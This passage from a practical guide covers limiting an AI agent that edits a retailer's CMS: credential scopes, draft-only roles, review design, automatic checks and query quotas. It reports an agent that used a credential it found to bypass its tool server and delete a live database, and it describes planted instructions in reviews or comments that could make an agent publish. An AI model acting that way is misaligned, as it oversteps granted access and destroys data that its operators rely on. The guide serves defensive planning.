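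Railway later confirmed to Live Science that it had restored all the data, but did not say whether it used its own disaster backups or other internal copies. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, people who deleted a volume in the company's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. *Undoable volume deletes* (Railway, 2026) announced on 1 May that the company had extended the 48-hour window to deletions sent by programs. Railway also now delays the deletion of backups.

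Railway had reason to know about the gap. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

Crane complains that Railway's credentials had no scopes and that each one could do everything. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. According to Railway's *Public API*, a customer can restrict a credential to one workspace, or to one environment of one project, but these options don't limit what the credential can do there.

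A credential limited to the test environment would have protected the live database, but one for the live environment might not have, even if PocketOS needed it only for domains. In September, 0xsikipon reported in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that Railway's narrowest credentials could still delete volumes, though not rename them. *Scopes for API Tokens* describes DigitalOcean's alternative, a separate scope for each kind of resource and action. DigitalOcean's two broad options, read-only and full access, automatically cover new functions as the company adds them, so an agent with either one can gain abilities without anyone deciding to grant them.

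Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server because it has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", but this overstates the protection. The agent at PocketOS bypassed the MCP server and sent the command to delete the volume directly, using a credential it had found. A fixed set of tools can't prevent that. The undo period is an improvement, but it helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, and the retailer might not notice a deleted entry for weeks.

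### A plugin that published the agent's credential

AI Engine, a WordPress plugin with more than 100,000 active installations, lets an agent manage a site, including its user accounts, through MCP. In October 2025 it had a flaw (CVE-2025-11749) that exposed the agent's credential to anyone who looked for it.

The plugin had an option called "No-Auth URL", which put the credential inside the web address that the agent connected to. WordPress sites publish an index of the addresses that programs can call, and the plugin did not exclude this one. An outsider could copy the credential from the index and use the agent's tools to become an administrator of the site. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. The option was off by default, so the number of sites at serious risk was far lower than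 the 100,000 in the title.

The researcher Emiliano Versini reported the flaw on 4 October, one day after it appeared. Wordfence, a WordPress security company, confirmed it and sent the details to the developer on 14 October, and the developer fixed it in version 3.1.4 on 19 October. The new version keeps the address out of the index, but anyone who had already copied the credential could keep using it, so affected owners also had to replace it.

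The damage would have been smaller if the credential had given access only to content. An agent that refreshes product pages never needs to edit user accounts, and the retailer should reject any plugin that can't withhold that permission.

### Keeping the credential short-lived and out of reach

The agent's program needs the credential but the model doesn't, so the credential should never appear in the model's instructions or in a file the model can open. Storyblok and Contentful both suggest storing credentials in environment variables, which are settings a computer passes to the programs it runs. This keeps credentials out of published code, but an agent that can run commands under the same login can still read them, so the retailer's agent shouldn't have a command line.

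Credentials the agent can find matter as much as those it is given. The PocketOS agent did its damage with one that nobody had given it. An agent running on an editor's laptop may find the editor's CMS login there, or an old keyword-service key that isn't subject to the agent's query limit. Running the agent on a separate machine, or under a separate user account on a server, with nothing else stored there, keeps such credentials out of its reach.

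If a credential expires soon, a thief who copies it has less time to use it. Contentful's personal credentials never expire unless their creator sets a lifetime, and 30 days would be reasonable for the retailer. Administrators can list all credentials in the organisation and filter for those without an expiry date. For file uploads, Contentful's hosted server uses a secret address that accepts only one file and expires after an hour.

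Signing in through the browser avoids having to create a long-lived key and paste it into a file. This also works with a dedicated account if the retailer signs in as the agent. Scheduled runs may still need a stored credential. In Strapi, at least, revoking a credential takes effect on the next request.

### Testing that forbidden calls fail

Some websites accept edits from the public. Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to one of them, a German wiki. The retailer should therefore test whether an agent with "read-only" access can write, instead of assuming that it can't.

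The tester should send each forbidden call directly, using the agent's credential. If the tester instead asks the agent to delete a page and the page remains, it may be unclear whether the CMS blocked the call or the model never made it. The tests should run on the live environment, since permissions can differ in the test copy, but they should target only entries, files and content types created for testing.

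The response to a test call doesn't always show whether the agent has permission. Contentful's hosted server returns a "Forbidden" error if someone connects through an environment's alias instead of its real name, whatever the agent's permissions are. Railway can return a success status code for a request it has denied, with "Not Authorized" in the message. Strapi's trial runs delete nothing even when the credential permits deletion. To avoid misreading a result, the tester should repeat each call from an administrator's account, where it should succeed, and check what changed in the CMS.

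If the agent has its own account, one round of tests covers everyone who uses it. If it acts as each user instead, the administrator has to test every role. Either way, the administrator has to repeat the tests after any change to a role, a plugin or the list of tools.

The retailer's tester first confirms that the agent's credential can read a product page, create an entry and edit a description. These calls should then fail:

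1. Add a field to a spare content type, then delete the field.
2. Delete a spare entry, and archive another.
3. Change the price on a spare product page. If the CMS can't restrict fields, this call will succeed, and the retailer has to cover the gap in review.
4. Edit a spare copy of the returns policy.
5. Replace or delete a spare image file.
6. Publish a spare draft, and take a spare live page offline.
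7. Edit a description in a language the agent doesn't work in.
8. Repeat a permitted edit, but name another site or environment in the call.
9. Create a user, change the agent's own role, and create a new credential.
10. Call a switched-off tool by its exact name.
11. Delete a spare entry through any general-purpose tool the server offers.
12. Open the file that holds the credential, using the agent's own tools.
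13. Read a page with a credential that the administrator has just revoked.

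## Keeping the agent's work in draft

In draft-only mode, an agent can prepare content but cannot make it public. An administrator can set this up with an instruction, a default, a forced status or a role, and these differ in how much they rely on the agent to comply.

### Four ways to set it up

The weakest way to keep the agent's work in draft is an instruction such as "save everything as a draft". The agent still has the publishing tool, so a misunderstanding is enough to put a page live. If an editor asks the agent to get the trail shoe ready for the winter sale, the model may take "ready" to mean published. If a planted review tells the agent to publish, only the model's own judgement can prevent it.

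A tool is a little safer if new posts are saved as drafts when the agent doesn't set a status. WordPress.com works this way, and so does a content plugin in the Craft CMS store. This default doesn't stop an agent from setting the status to "published" or calling a separate publishing tool, and it doesn't apply to edits to existing content.

A server can instead rewrite every status to draft, so a request for a published post produces a draft even if it results from a mistake or an injected instruction. But an agent with a credential that works elsewhere can still bypass the server. Another risk is that switching a published WordPress page to draft hides it from visitors, as LeagueApps' *Draft, Published, and Scheduled* warns. If the server rewrote the status on edits as well as on new posts, each refresh would take a product page offline, up to 120 a day at the retailer's rate.

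The strongest option is to give the agent a role without the right to publish, because the CMS should then refuse to publish its work whichever tool it uses. A manipulated agent could still flood the editors with bad drafts, or write a false claim plausible enough for an editor to approve. It could also destroy colleagues' unfinished work. In Strapi, for example, an agent needs only permission to update to use the tool that discards a draft and returns to the published version.

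The name of a role doesn't reliably show whether it can publish. An Author can publish their own posts in WordPress but can't publish in Contentful. The closest WordPress role is Contributor, which has a "Submit for Review" button in place of "Publish", according to PublishPress, a maker of WordPress plugins. Even a Contributor may have more rights than expected. A plugin can add rights to the role, and WordPress stores them in its database, as johnbillion points out in a reply to the bug report *edit_published_posts capability is broken*. Deactivating the plugin may not remove those rights.

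### A plugin that published drafts

Developer Unaib Amir released Agent Abilities for MCP, a plugin that connects agents to self-hosted WordPress sites, on 2 July 2026. All 153 of its tools are off until an administrator enables them, and the agent acts as an ordinary WordPress user. Even with these precautions, the plugin could publish a post that was supposed to stay in draft.

According to *Agent Abilities for MCP* (Amir, 2026), the plugin ignored the status an agent requested when creating content. If an agent asked for a draft, the plugin published a live post and reported success, so the agent would then tell the editor that the draft was waiting. Version 1.4.2, released on 27 July, fixed the fault. The WordPress plugin directory listed only about ten active installations in early August, so the fault probably affected few sites.

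The same release fixed a fault that let Contributors, who don't have the right to publish, put a post live by scheduling it for a future date. The plugin had not treated scheduling as publishing. The internal WordPress function that saves posts doesn't check permissions, so each plugin that calls it has to make the check itself.

The plugin also has a force-to-draft setting. It was off by default in July, and *Agent Abilities for MCP* still listed it that way at version 1.7.1. The listing doesn't explain what the setting does to a post that is already live, so an owner should try it on a spare page first. The plugin also can't force anything to draft if the agent bypasses it. Amir warns that an Application Password, a WordPress credential for programs, works across the whole site and is limited only by the user's role. Signing in through the browser is safer because it creates a credential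 that works only with the plugin.

A Contributor account would probably have stopped the draft fault, because the plugin had required publishing rights for all publishing since version 1.2.0. It would not have stopped the scheduling fault. An instruction would not have prevented the draft fault, because the agent was already following one. The retailer should therefore combine a restricted role with a forced draft status, if its CMS offers one, and check the public page, since the tool's report can be wrong.

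### Edits to a page that is already live

Every refresh edits a page that is already live, and CMS products treat such edits differently.

| System | Where an edit to a live entry goes | When visitors see it at once |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress | The live page | Always, unless a plugin holds the edit back |
| Contentful | A newer version of the entry | Only if the agent also publishes |
| Sanity | A draft or a planned release | If the document type has "liveEdit" turned on |
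| Strapi | The entry's draft | If "Draft & Publish" is off for the content type |

WPBeginner's *How to Save Changes Without Publishing in WordPress* explains that saving an update immediately overwrites the live text. WordPress.com shows a warning, but it doesn't stop the change from going live.

A Contributor avoids the problem only because the role can't edit published posts, even its own. The safest WordPress role therefore can't refresh published posts. Toolset, which sells a plugin for managing permissions, describes a workaround that lets users edit published posts without the right to publish. This would defeat draft-only mode for an agent, since every edit would go straight to the live site. Toolset also notes that someone who isn't trusted to publish isn't trusted to edit live content either.

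A better solution is for the agent to work on a copy. WPBeginner recommends the plugin Yoast Duplicate Post, whose "Rewrite & Republish" feature makes a private copy that an editor can later publish over the original. Another plugin, DraftFence AI Review, stores the AI's edits as proposals, shows the text before and after, and can roll back a proposal after approval. Without either plugin, an agent with the Contributor role can write the new description in a new draft, and an editor can paste it into the live page, which is slow but requires no extra rights.

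In Contentful and Strapi, withholding the right to publish normally keeps the agent's edits in draft. But if "Draft & Publish" is off for a Strapi content type, every save is public. Strapi also doesn't generate a publishing tool for that type, so an administrator might wrongly conclude that the agent can't publish.

Sanity has a similar problem. According to the tool notes that Scalekit reproduces, document types with liveEdit have no separate draft stage, so edits to them don't stay in draft. The retailer should ask its developers for a list of such types before it relies on drafts in either system.

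### Actions that have no draft

PPC Land reported that an agent on WordPress.com can approve pending comments. Approving one makes a stranger's text public in a single call, and that text might contain spam or instructions aimed at the next agent that reads the page. The archived WordPress documentation page *Roles and Capabilities* lists comment moderation and publishing as separate rights, so removing one doesn't remove the other.

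Changes to categories and menus usually take effect immediately too. Renaming the category "Trail shoes" can change a heading on hundreds of pages, and a wrong menu link appears on every page that shows the menu.

Many systems give an uploaded file its own web address as soon as the upload finishes, and anyone who has the address can open the file, even if no page links to it. If the agent uploads a supplier's price list while working on a draft, outsiders may be able to open the price list even though the page is still private. In Sanity's media library, a change to a file's title stays in draft, but a change to who can open the file takes effect immediately.

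Each of these actions needs its own setting. The retailer's agent doesn't need to moderate comments or change menus and categories, so it shouldn't have those tools. Since version 1.7.0, Agent Abilities for MCP has had a button that enables all the ordinary writing tools in a section at once. An administrator who only wants the agent to draft posts should tick the boxes one by one instead.

### When something else publishes the draft

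Scheduling has repeatedly caused trouble in WordPress. Years before agents, SimpleBugReporter described a gap in the Contributor role in *Capability missing for editing scheduled posts created by one self*. After an editor approved a Contributor's post and scheduled it for three hours later, the Contributor could still rewrite it, even five seconds before it went live, when nobody would have a chance to review the change. WordPress 4.4 fixed this by applying the same editing rights to scheduled posts as to published ones. A site owner then asked how to restore the old behaviour, and another participant pointed to a way to do it with custom code, so some sites may still have the gap.

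The first public release of the plugin *Postnova for MCP* had a different fault. Its scheduling tool published posts immediately. Including the fault in Agent Abilities for MCP, three separate pieces of software had scheduling failures, and testing only the publish button would have missed all of them.

A grouped release publishes many entries together. An agent using Sanity's tools can add a page to an existing release without publishing anything itself. If an editor has reviewed 60 pages for the winter range and the agent adds another before the release goes out, that page goes live too. The editor should therefore compare the release's pages with the approved list just before publishing. Sanity's tool for creating releases can't schedule them. It records the intended date as a note, and someone has to schedule the release elsewhere.

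Colleagues can publish the agent's work by accident, because publishing in Contentful normally covers the whole entry. If the agent has saved a new description for a trail shoe, and an editor who doesn't know about it corrects the price and clicks "publish", both changes go live.

Automations can also publish an agent's drafts. Postly's *Draft-first AI automation* describes a tool for social media posts in which agents create drafts and never publish directly. Rules then choose a time slot for each draft, and the tool asks for approval only if the account requires it. Otherwise, a post can go out without anyone having read it. Similarly, if a CMS rule runs at 6 a.m. and publishes every entry marked "ready", an agent that can mark entries "ready" can get them published even if its role doesn't allow it to publish.

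### Drafts compared with a staging environment

A staging environment is a separate copy of the website where people can test changes before moving them to the live site. Drafts hide individual texts from visitors. Staging also covers changes that have no draft, such as deletions and edits to menus, categories or content types, and lets editors see all the changes together.

Neither arrangement protects the query allowance, because the keyword service counts queries from the staging site like any others. A staging site may also be connected to the live newsletter or product feed, so test text can reach customers. A staging site protects the live site only if the agent has no credential for the live site. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was working in a test environment.

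The main difficulty is moving the changes back to the live site. In one working week, the retailer's agent would change 600 entries on staging, a fifth of the site if it never edited the same entry twice. If editors changed 50 entries on the live site that week, an average of ten would have changed in both places, and that number would grow the longer the two copies were kept separate. Copying the staging versions across would erase the editors' corrections on those ten, so somebody would have to compare them by hand.

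Copying the entire site back is worse for a shop because WordPress keeps posts, comments and often orders in one database. Replacing the live database with the staging copy would delete every order placed since the copy was made. Moving only the changed entries avoids this, but links can break if a page refers to an entry that exists only on staging.

Drafts are better for daily refreshes because each one stays attached to the page it will replace. The retailer should use staging for changes to content types and templates, and for the agent's first trial runs.

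### The case for letting the agent publish

Draft-only mode takes up editors' time. If an editor needs two minutes per change, 120 changes a day take four hours. Editors under that pressure may start approving changes unread, and review then still takes time but prevents few mistakes. Craft CMS's plugin store advertises work on this scale, such as updating links across a whole site and fixing pricing text on hundreds of items.

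High volume alone is not a strong reason to let the agent publish directly. If 300 pages need the same new link, an editor can approve the replacement once, and an ordinary script can apply it exactly. Having the model make those edits would only add the risk of a different mistake on each page. Direct publishing makes more sense for small corrections that vary from page to page, such as fixing typing errors or adding missing image descriptions for blind visitors.

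The agent can help with urgent corrections without being allowed to publish them. If a page gives the wrong safety warning at midnight, waiting until nine could hurt someone, but an on-call editor can publish a correction with one click. The slow part is finding the affected pages and writing the correction, which the agent can do in draft. If nobody is on call, the retailer could let an ordinary program take specific pages offline when a check fails, so that no model has to write a safety warning unsupervised.

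Direct publishing is reasonable when all of these conditions hold:

- The CMS restricts the agent to fields where an error is cheap, and never to prices, legal text or product claims.
- The CMS keeps the old text, and the retailer has practised restoring it.
- A program can detect most bad results, for example by testing every link.
- The agent reads no text from outsiders during the task.
- A hard limit stops it after a small number of changes, well before the next product feed or newsletter copies them.
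- The entry has no other unpublished changes.

The last condition matters even when the agent can edit only one field. If a colleague has left a half-finished description on the page, an agent that fixes a typo in another field and publishes the page would make the description public too. In Contentful, a program can check for unpublished changes before the agent starts by comparing the entry's version numbers.

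Even then, some errors get through. If one change in 100 is wrong and the agent publishes 120 a day, an average of 1.2 bad changes go live each day. If it takes five working days to notice each one, about six are live at any time. That is tolerable for image descriptions, but not for claims that a shoe is waterproof. The retailer should use a separate account for any work an agent may publish directly, so that the agent that refreshes product pages stays in draft-only mode.

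### One product page from draft to publication

This walk-through uses Contentful because the permissions chosen for the retailer's agent were for Contentful's hosted server. The agent reads the trail shoe's page, runs its keyword queries and saves a new description, which moves the page from version 8 to version 9. The published version should still be 7, and shoppers should still see the old text.

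An editor then reads the draft and publishes it. The published version becomes 9 and the current version becomes 10. After the agent first saves the text and before the editor publishes it, the text could go live by accident in several ways. The retailer should test each one on a spare page before the agent starts work.

| Point in the process | What could go wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the description | The edit appears on the live page | Open the page without logging in, and check that the published version number hasn't changed |
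| The agent finishes the task | It schedules publication instead of publishing | With the agent's credential, schedule the page for five minutes later and wait ten |
| The agent uploads a photo | Outsiders can open the file before the page is live | Open the file's address in a private browser window |
| The draft waits for review | An automation publishes it, or another system reads drafts | Leave it overnight, then check the page, the site's search and the product feed |
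| A colleague corrects the price | The new description goes live with the price | Correct the price from an editor's account and publish |
| An editor approves the text | The agent changes it again before publication | Save another edit with the agent's credential after approval, then publish |
| The editor publishes the page | Linked drafts go live with it | Link a spare draft of a size chart, publish the page and look for the chart |

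The price test will probably fail, because publishing an entry publishes every field in it. The retailer could have the agent write to a separate "proposed description" field that the website doesn't display. Publishing a new price would then leave the visible description unchanged, and an editor would move the proposed text across after reading it. Developers have to keep the extra field out of the product feed and the site's search, and the agent's role should let it edit that field but not the visible one. On Contentful, that restriction requires the Premium plan.

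To guard against edits after approval, the editor should note the version number they read and publish only if it is still current. If the editor approved version 9 and the page is now at version 10, someone has changed it since, and the editor needs to read it again, however small the change.

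## Reviewing changes before they go live

In draft-only mode, an editor must approve each page before it goes live, but the editor can still miss problems. The chance of catching them depends largely on what the editor can see when asked to approve the page and how many drafts are waiting.

### Tool calls, plans and finished changes

In the chat window, a person can approve each tool call before the agent's program sends it, but the prompt shows only that step. On WordPress.com, the agent describes the change it is about to make. Most prompts in real products show only a one-line raw command, which tells the user very little, according to a comparison of approval designs in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that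 didn't make the command's effect clear.

This kind of approval can stop a query or a deletion, neither of which has a draft stage. But each day the retailer's agent runs 600 queries and saves 120 changes, so its editors would have to answer 720 prompts, not counting calls that only read a page.

A plan is an outline of the work that the agent writes before it changes anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it explores the code and proposes changes but can't edit files until the user approves. An editor reading the plan for the trail shoe could spot that it lists last year's version. But the plan doesn't contain the new wording, and the agent may already have used up part of the query allowance preparing it, since queries only read data and a block on edits doesn't stop them.

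Reviewing the finished diff means comparing the old and new versions in the CMS. It is the only one of these approvals that shows the exact words shoppers will read. WordPress 7.0 marks additions in green, changed sections in yellow and deletions in red, according to Yoast's *WordPress 7.0 is out*. The comparison covers one entry at a time, so it doesn't show a deleted file or a change to another page. On WordPress, an edit to a published page is already live when it appears in the comparison, unless a plugin holds it back.

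### Ten posts with missing banners

On 29 November 2026, a publishing agent at the WordPress company Wbcom Designs called one of the company's own blog tools with its default settings. With those settings, the tool deleted the old featured images of ten posts. A featured image is the picture WordPress shows with a post in lists and usually at the top of the page. The posts still used the deleted files as banners in their text, so all ten were ready to go live with broken pictures. Dubey, who describes the incident, attributes it to a default that was wrong for that caller, not to the agent or a colleague.

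An editor who approved a plan to "replace the featured image" would have unknowingly approved the deletion too, since the plan wouldn't have mentioned it. A prompt for each tool call would probably have failed as well, even if it showed every setting the agent sent, because a default applies when the agent leaves a setting out. A diff of the finished change would have shown the editor a new featured image and unchanged text. Only a preview of the whole page would have shown the gap where the banner used to be.

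A written rule against deleting wouldn't have helped an agent that didn't know its tool deleted anything. Dubey's company now wants its tools to show a preview before a change, refuse when unsure and never delete by default. Other software already has similar safeguards. *Media Cleaner*, a WordPress plugin that agents can use to remove unused files, sends them to the trash and asks for separate confirmation before deleting them permanently. Demand IQ's *Delete an image* describes a presentation service that refuses to delete an image while any presentation still uses it. This stricter rule protects better because it doesn't depend on a person knowing where else the image appears.

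Dubey also has every agent report in the same short format: what it did, the items and addresses involved, the checks it ran and any failures. A person can then scan five reports in a few minutes and spot an empty field. The retailer should add a field for anything removed, and a program should fill it in from the CMS, because an agent's own report would omit any deletion the agent didn't detect.

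### How often people click "approve"

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

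Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked the same commands 89% of the time, regardless of session length. Adding the human reviewers to the automated check would have caught only six more commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing prompts with its own product. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so people guarding their own website may do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the planted command was meant to be obvious. The decline over a session is the most worrying result for the retailer, whose editors would see more than 50 prompts before finishing their second task of the day.

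Some users stop reading approval prompts, and others switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 80 of the 290 damage reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may equally reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that stops asking after ten approvals could therefore be responding to the user's fatigue.

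### Reviewers who follow the machine

Reading a finished text takes more thought than answering a prompt, but reviewers of machine output are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it.

The experiment closest to the retailer's work is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures counted. Similarly, an editor is more likely to notice a mistyped weight than a "waterproof" claim that the supplier's test doesn't support.

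A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it. Participants who had to correct each figure they rejected made fewer rejections, but their overall accuracy didn't suffer because they raised fewer false alarms. This is a reason for the retailer to let editors send a draft back with one click rather than making them rewrite it.

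Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Very experienced readers did so 45.5% of the time, down from 82.3%.

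Other studies find much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate per wrong suggestion must be higher. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) puts the rate of switching to wrong advice at 9.0% for the general public and 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts were doing a task from their own work.

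The retailer's editors are experts at their own task too, so they will probably do better than crowdworkers. But the pathologists and the cadets gave their own answers before they saw the machine's, whereas an editor who opens a finished description hasn't formed a view. It may help editors to look up the material, weight and care instructions on the supplier's sheet before opening the draft. None of these studies tested that on product pages, but it takes less than a minute.

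### Fewer and better approvals

If people stop reading because there are too many uninformative prompts, the obvious remedy is to ask less often and show more each time. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so they evidently engage with plans. But they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found a danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

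Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four designs for presenting an agent's requests. Eighty volunteers each saw one design and judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a harmless-looking file that it had built from the raw invoices.

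| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The call, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

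Better information clearly helped reviewers, but it took about twice as long to read. The benefit of the one-statement summary over the log is less certain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The two designs did equally badly on violations that depended on several earlier steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each.

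Even with the best design, reviewers let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they made only 12 decisions each and half the requests were unsafe. The study can't show whether they would stay attentive through 120 drafts with only two bad ones, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare. They also tested an automatic block based on the same records, without a human reviewer. It cut the unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100.

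So the retailer should replace approvals in the chat window with one review per task, in which the editor sees the request, all eight differences and a list of anything removed. That reduces 720 interruptions a day to 15 reviews, but the editor still has just as many facts to check. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement at Adobe, where agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries and engineers review the finished changes, but it doesn't report how many errors the engineers miss.

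### Six hours of reading a day

An editor probably needs three minutes to compare a draft with the supplier's sheet, rather than the two minutes a quick read takes. For the day's 120 drafts, that is six hours, most of one person's working day.

Sampling is the usual way to reduce the review load. Suppose 2% of the changes are bad, or 2.4 a day. An editor who reviews a random sample of 50 and recognises every bad change has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of catching at least one. If the editor misses a quarter of the bad changes, that chance falls to about 53%.

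A sample of 50 of the day's 120 changes takes two and a half hours to review and contains, on average, one of the 2.4 bad changes. The other 1.4 go live. Sampling is much better at showing that something is wrong with the agent than at stopping every bad change. Over five working days, the samples have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one bad change.

Choosing drafts at random also wastes effort when the agent repeats one mistake on every page in a task, because the editor could find the mistake by checking one draft from each task. Checking those 15 drafts would take 45 minutes. If a draft is bad, the editor should hold back the whole task it came from.

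With two hours of review a day, the retailer can check 40 drafts. It could limit the agent to five tasks a day and read every draft. This is the right way to start, because the 2% rate is only an assumption and the retailer needs to measure its own. A clean run of 150 drafts would be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 2%, since at 2% such a run would happen only about 5% of the time.

After that, the editor could stretch the two hours by reading only some of the drafts. If 20 of the 120 drafts concern sensitive pages, such as those with safety or environmental claims, the editor can read all 20 in an hour. Reading one other draft from each task takes 45 minutes, which leaves 15 minutes for five drafts flagged by an automatic check. The other 80 would go live unread. At a 2% error rate, they contain 1.6 bad changes a day, and if each takes five working days to notice, about eight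 are live at any time. The retailer should accept that only if programs catch the expensive errors and nothing on those pages could hurt anyone. Otherwise, the agent should produce fewer drafts.

Measuring how often editors catch faulty drafts is also worthwhile. Once or twice a week, a colleague could plant a faulty draft, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and remove it if the editor approves it. These drafts should sit on spare pages that can't be published by accident.

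### What a program can check

An automatic check is equally thorough throughout the day. It should be an ordinary program outside the agent's control, and the system should block publishing until the draft passes or an editor overrides the check.

| Check | What the program does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Links and images | Opens every address in the draft and rejects websites that aren't on the retailer's list | A working link to the wrong shoe |
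| Prices | Compares every amount in the text with the shop's own price | "Half price" written in words |
| Required fields | Compares country of manufacture, material and sizes with the product database | A mistake in the database |
| Size of change | Flags a draft that loses a third of its text or alters a field outside the task | A deleted "not" |
| Claims | Flags words such as "waterproof", "recycled" and "safe" for full review | "Keeps your feet dry in any river" |

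The required-field check has to compare values as well as look for empty fields, because an agent that invents a country of manufacture still fills in the field. The image check would have found Wbcom's ten broken posts. A deletion can also damage pages outside the task, so the retailer should run the link and image check on all 3,000 pages every night.

A second language model could look for paraphrased claims that a word list misses. It should be able to add drafts to the editor's review queue but not remove them, because it reads the same text as the agent and an instruction planted there could mislead both.

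### When EU law requires a label

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and a transition period for older AI systems ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The possible penalty is 3% of turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*.

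Most of the retailer's pages fall outside the rule. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives product descriptions as an example of text that needs no label, as long as they make no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A page that calls the trail shoe "made from recycled plastic" may therefore fall under the rule, and so may an article on preventing foot injuries.

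For such pages, the Commission expects a person with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking, cursory approval and automated checks don't count as review, so neither the programs above nor a second model can replace the editor. A page that goes live unread because it wasn't in the sample would need a label.

Under the guidelines, the public should be able to find the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easily, for example in the website's terms and conditions. The guidelines don't prescribe a log of individual reviews. The voluntary code of practice asks signatories without existing media-law procedures for a written policy that names the responsible person or company and outlines the measures and staff that ensure review. The code explicitly doesn't require them to document each review.

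The retailer should still record each review of a sensitive page, because without a record it would struggle to prove that anyone had checked the facts. The record needs only the reviewer's name, the date, the version number and the source for each claim. The version number matters because any substantive AI edit after the editor's approval voids the exception, and the page then needs a new review or a label.

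## Dividing a monthly query allowance into limits

Review protects the website but not the query allowance, which needs limits that apply while the agent is running. The retailer's contract sets only one limit, 20,000 queries a month, and a single faulty task could use them all. The retailer needs smaller limits for each task and each day, counted in the supplier's unit.

### What one query costs

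The retailer's keyword service counts calls, so each query uses one unit. BigQuery, Google's data warehouse (a database for analysing very large tables), charges by the number of bytes a query reads. A query that reads three years of sales can cost a thousand times as much as one that reads a single day's, even if each returns only one line.

BigQuery customers can set a ceiling, called "maximum bytes billed", for each query. Before running a query, BigQuery estimates how much data it will read, according to Google Cloud's *Controlling your BigQuery costs*. A query over the ceiling fails without a charge, according to Progress' *MaximumBytesBilled* (2023). In Progress' program for connecting other software to BigQuery, a ceiling of 0 means no limit, so an administrator who enters 0 to block all queries would allow queries of any size.

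If a service doesn't estimate how many units a query will use, the retailer can read the meter, run one query and read the meter again. It should repeat this with more rows, a longer date range and a second country. If a query for a five-year history uses ten units, a limit of 100 queries per task allows up to 1,000 units, which is 5% of the allowance instead of the 0.5% that 100 one-unit queries would use. For such a service, the retailer should set the limits in units rather than queries.

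### What a data warehouse does at the limit

Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas* describes two daily quotas for BigQuery, one for a whole project and one for each user in it. In Google's example, ten users share 50 terabytes a day, and each can use up to 10. A user who reaches 10 terabytes gets errors, but the others can keep running queries. Once the project reaches 50 terabytes, nobody can run queries until midnight Pacific Time.

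The user quota is the same for everyone, so an administrator can't use it to give the agent a tighter limit than the staff. The administrator can instead give the agent a separate project with its own quota. Google suggests switching to another project to continue after a quota runs out, so the agent's credential should work only in the agent's project.

### When the agent and the website share a quota

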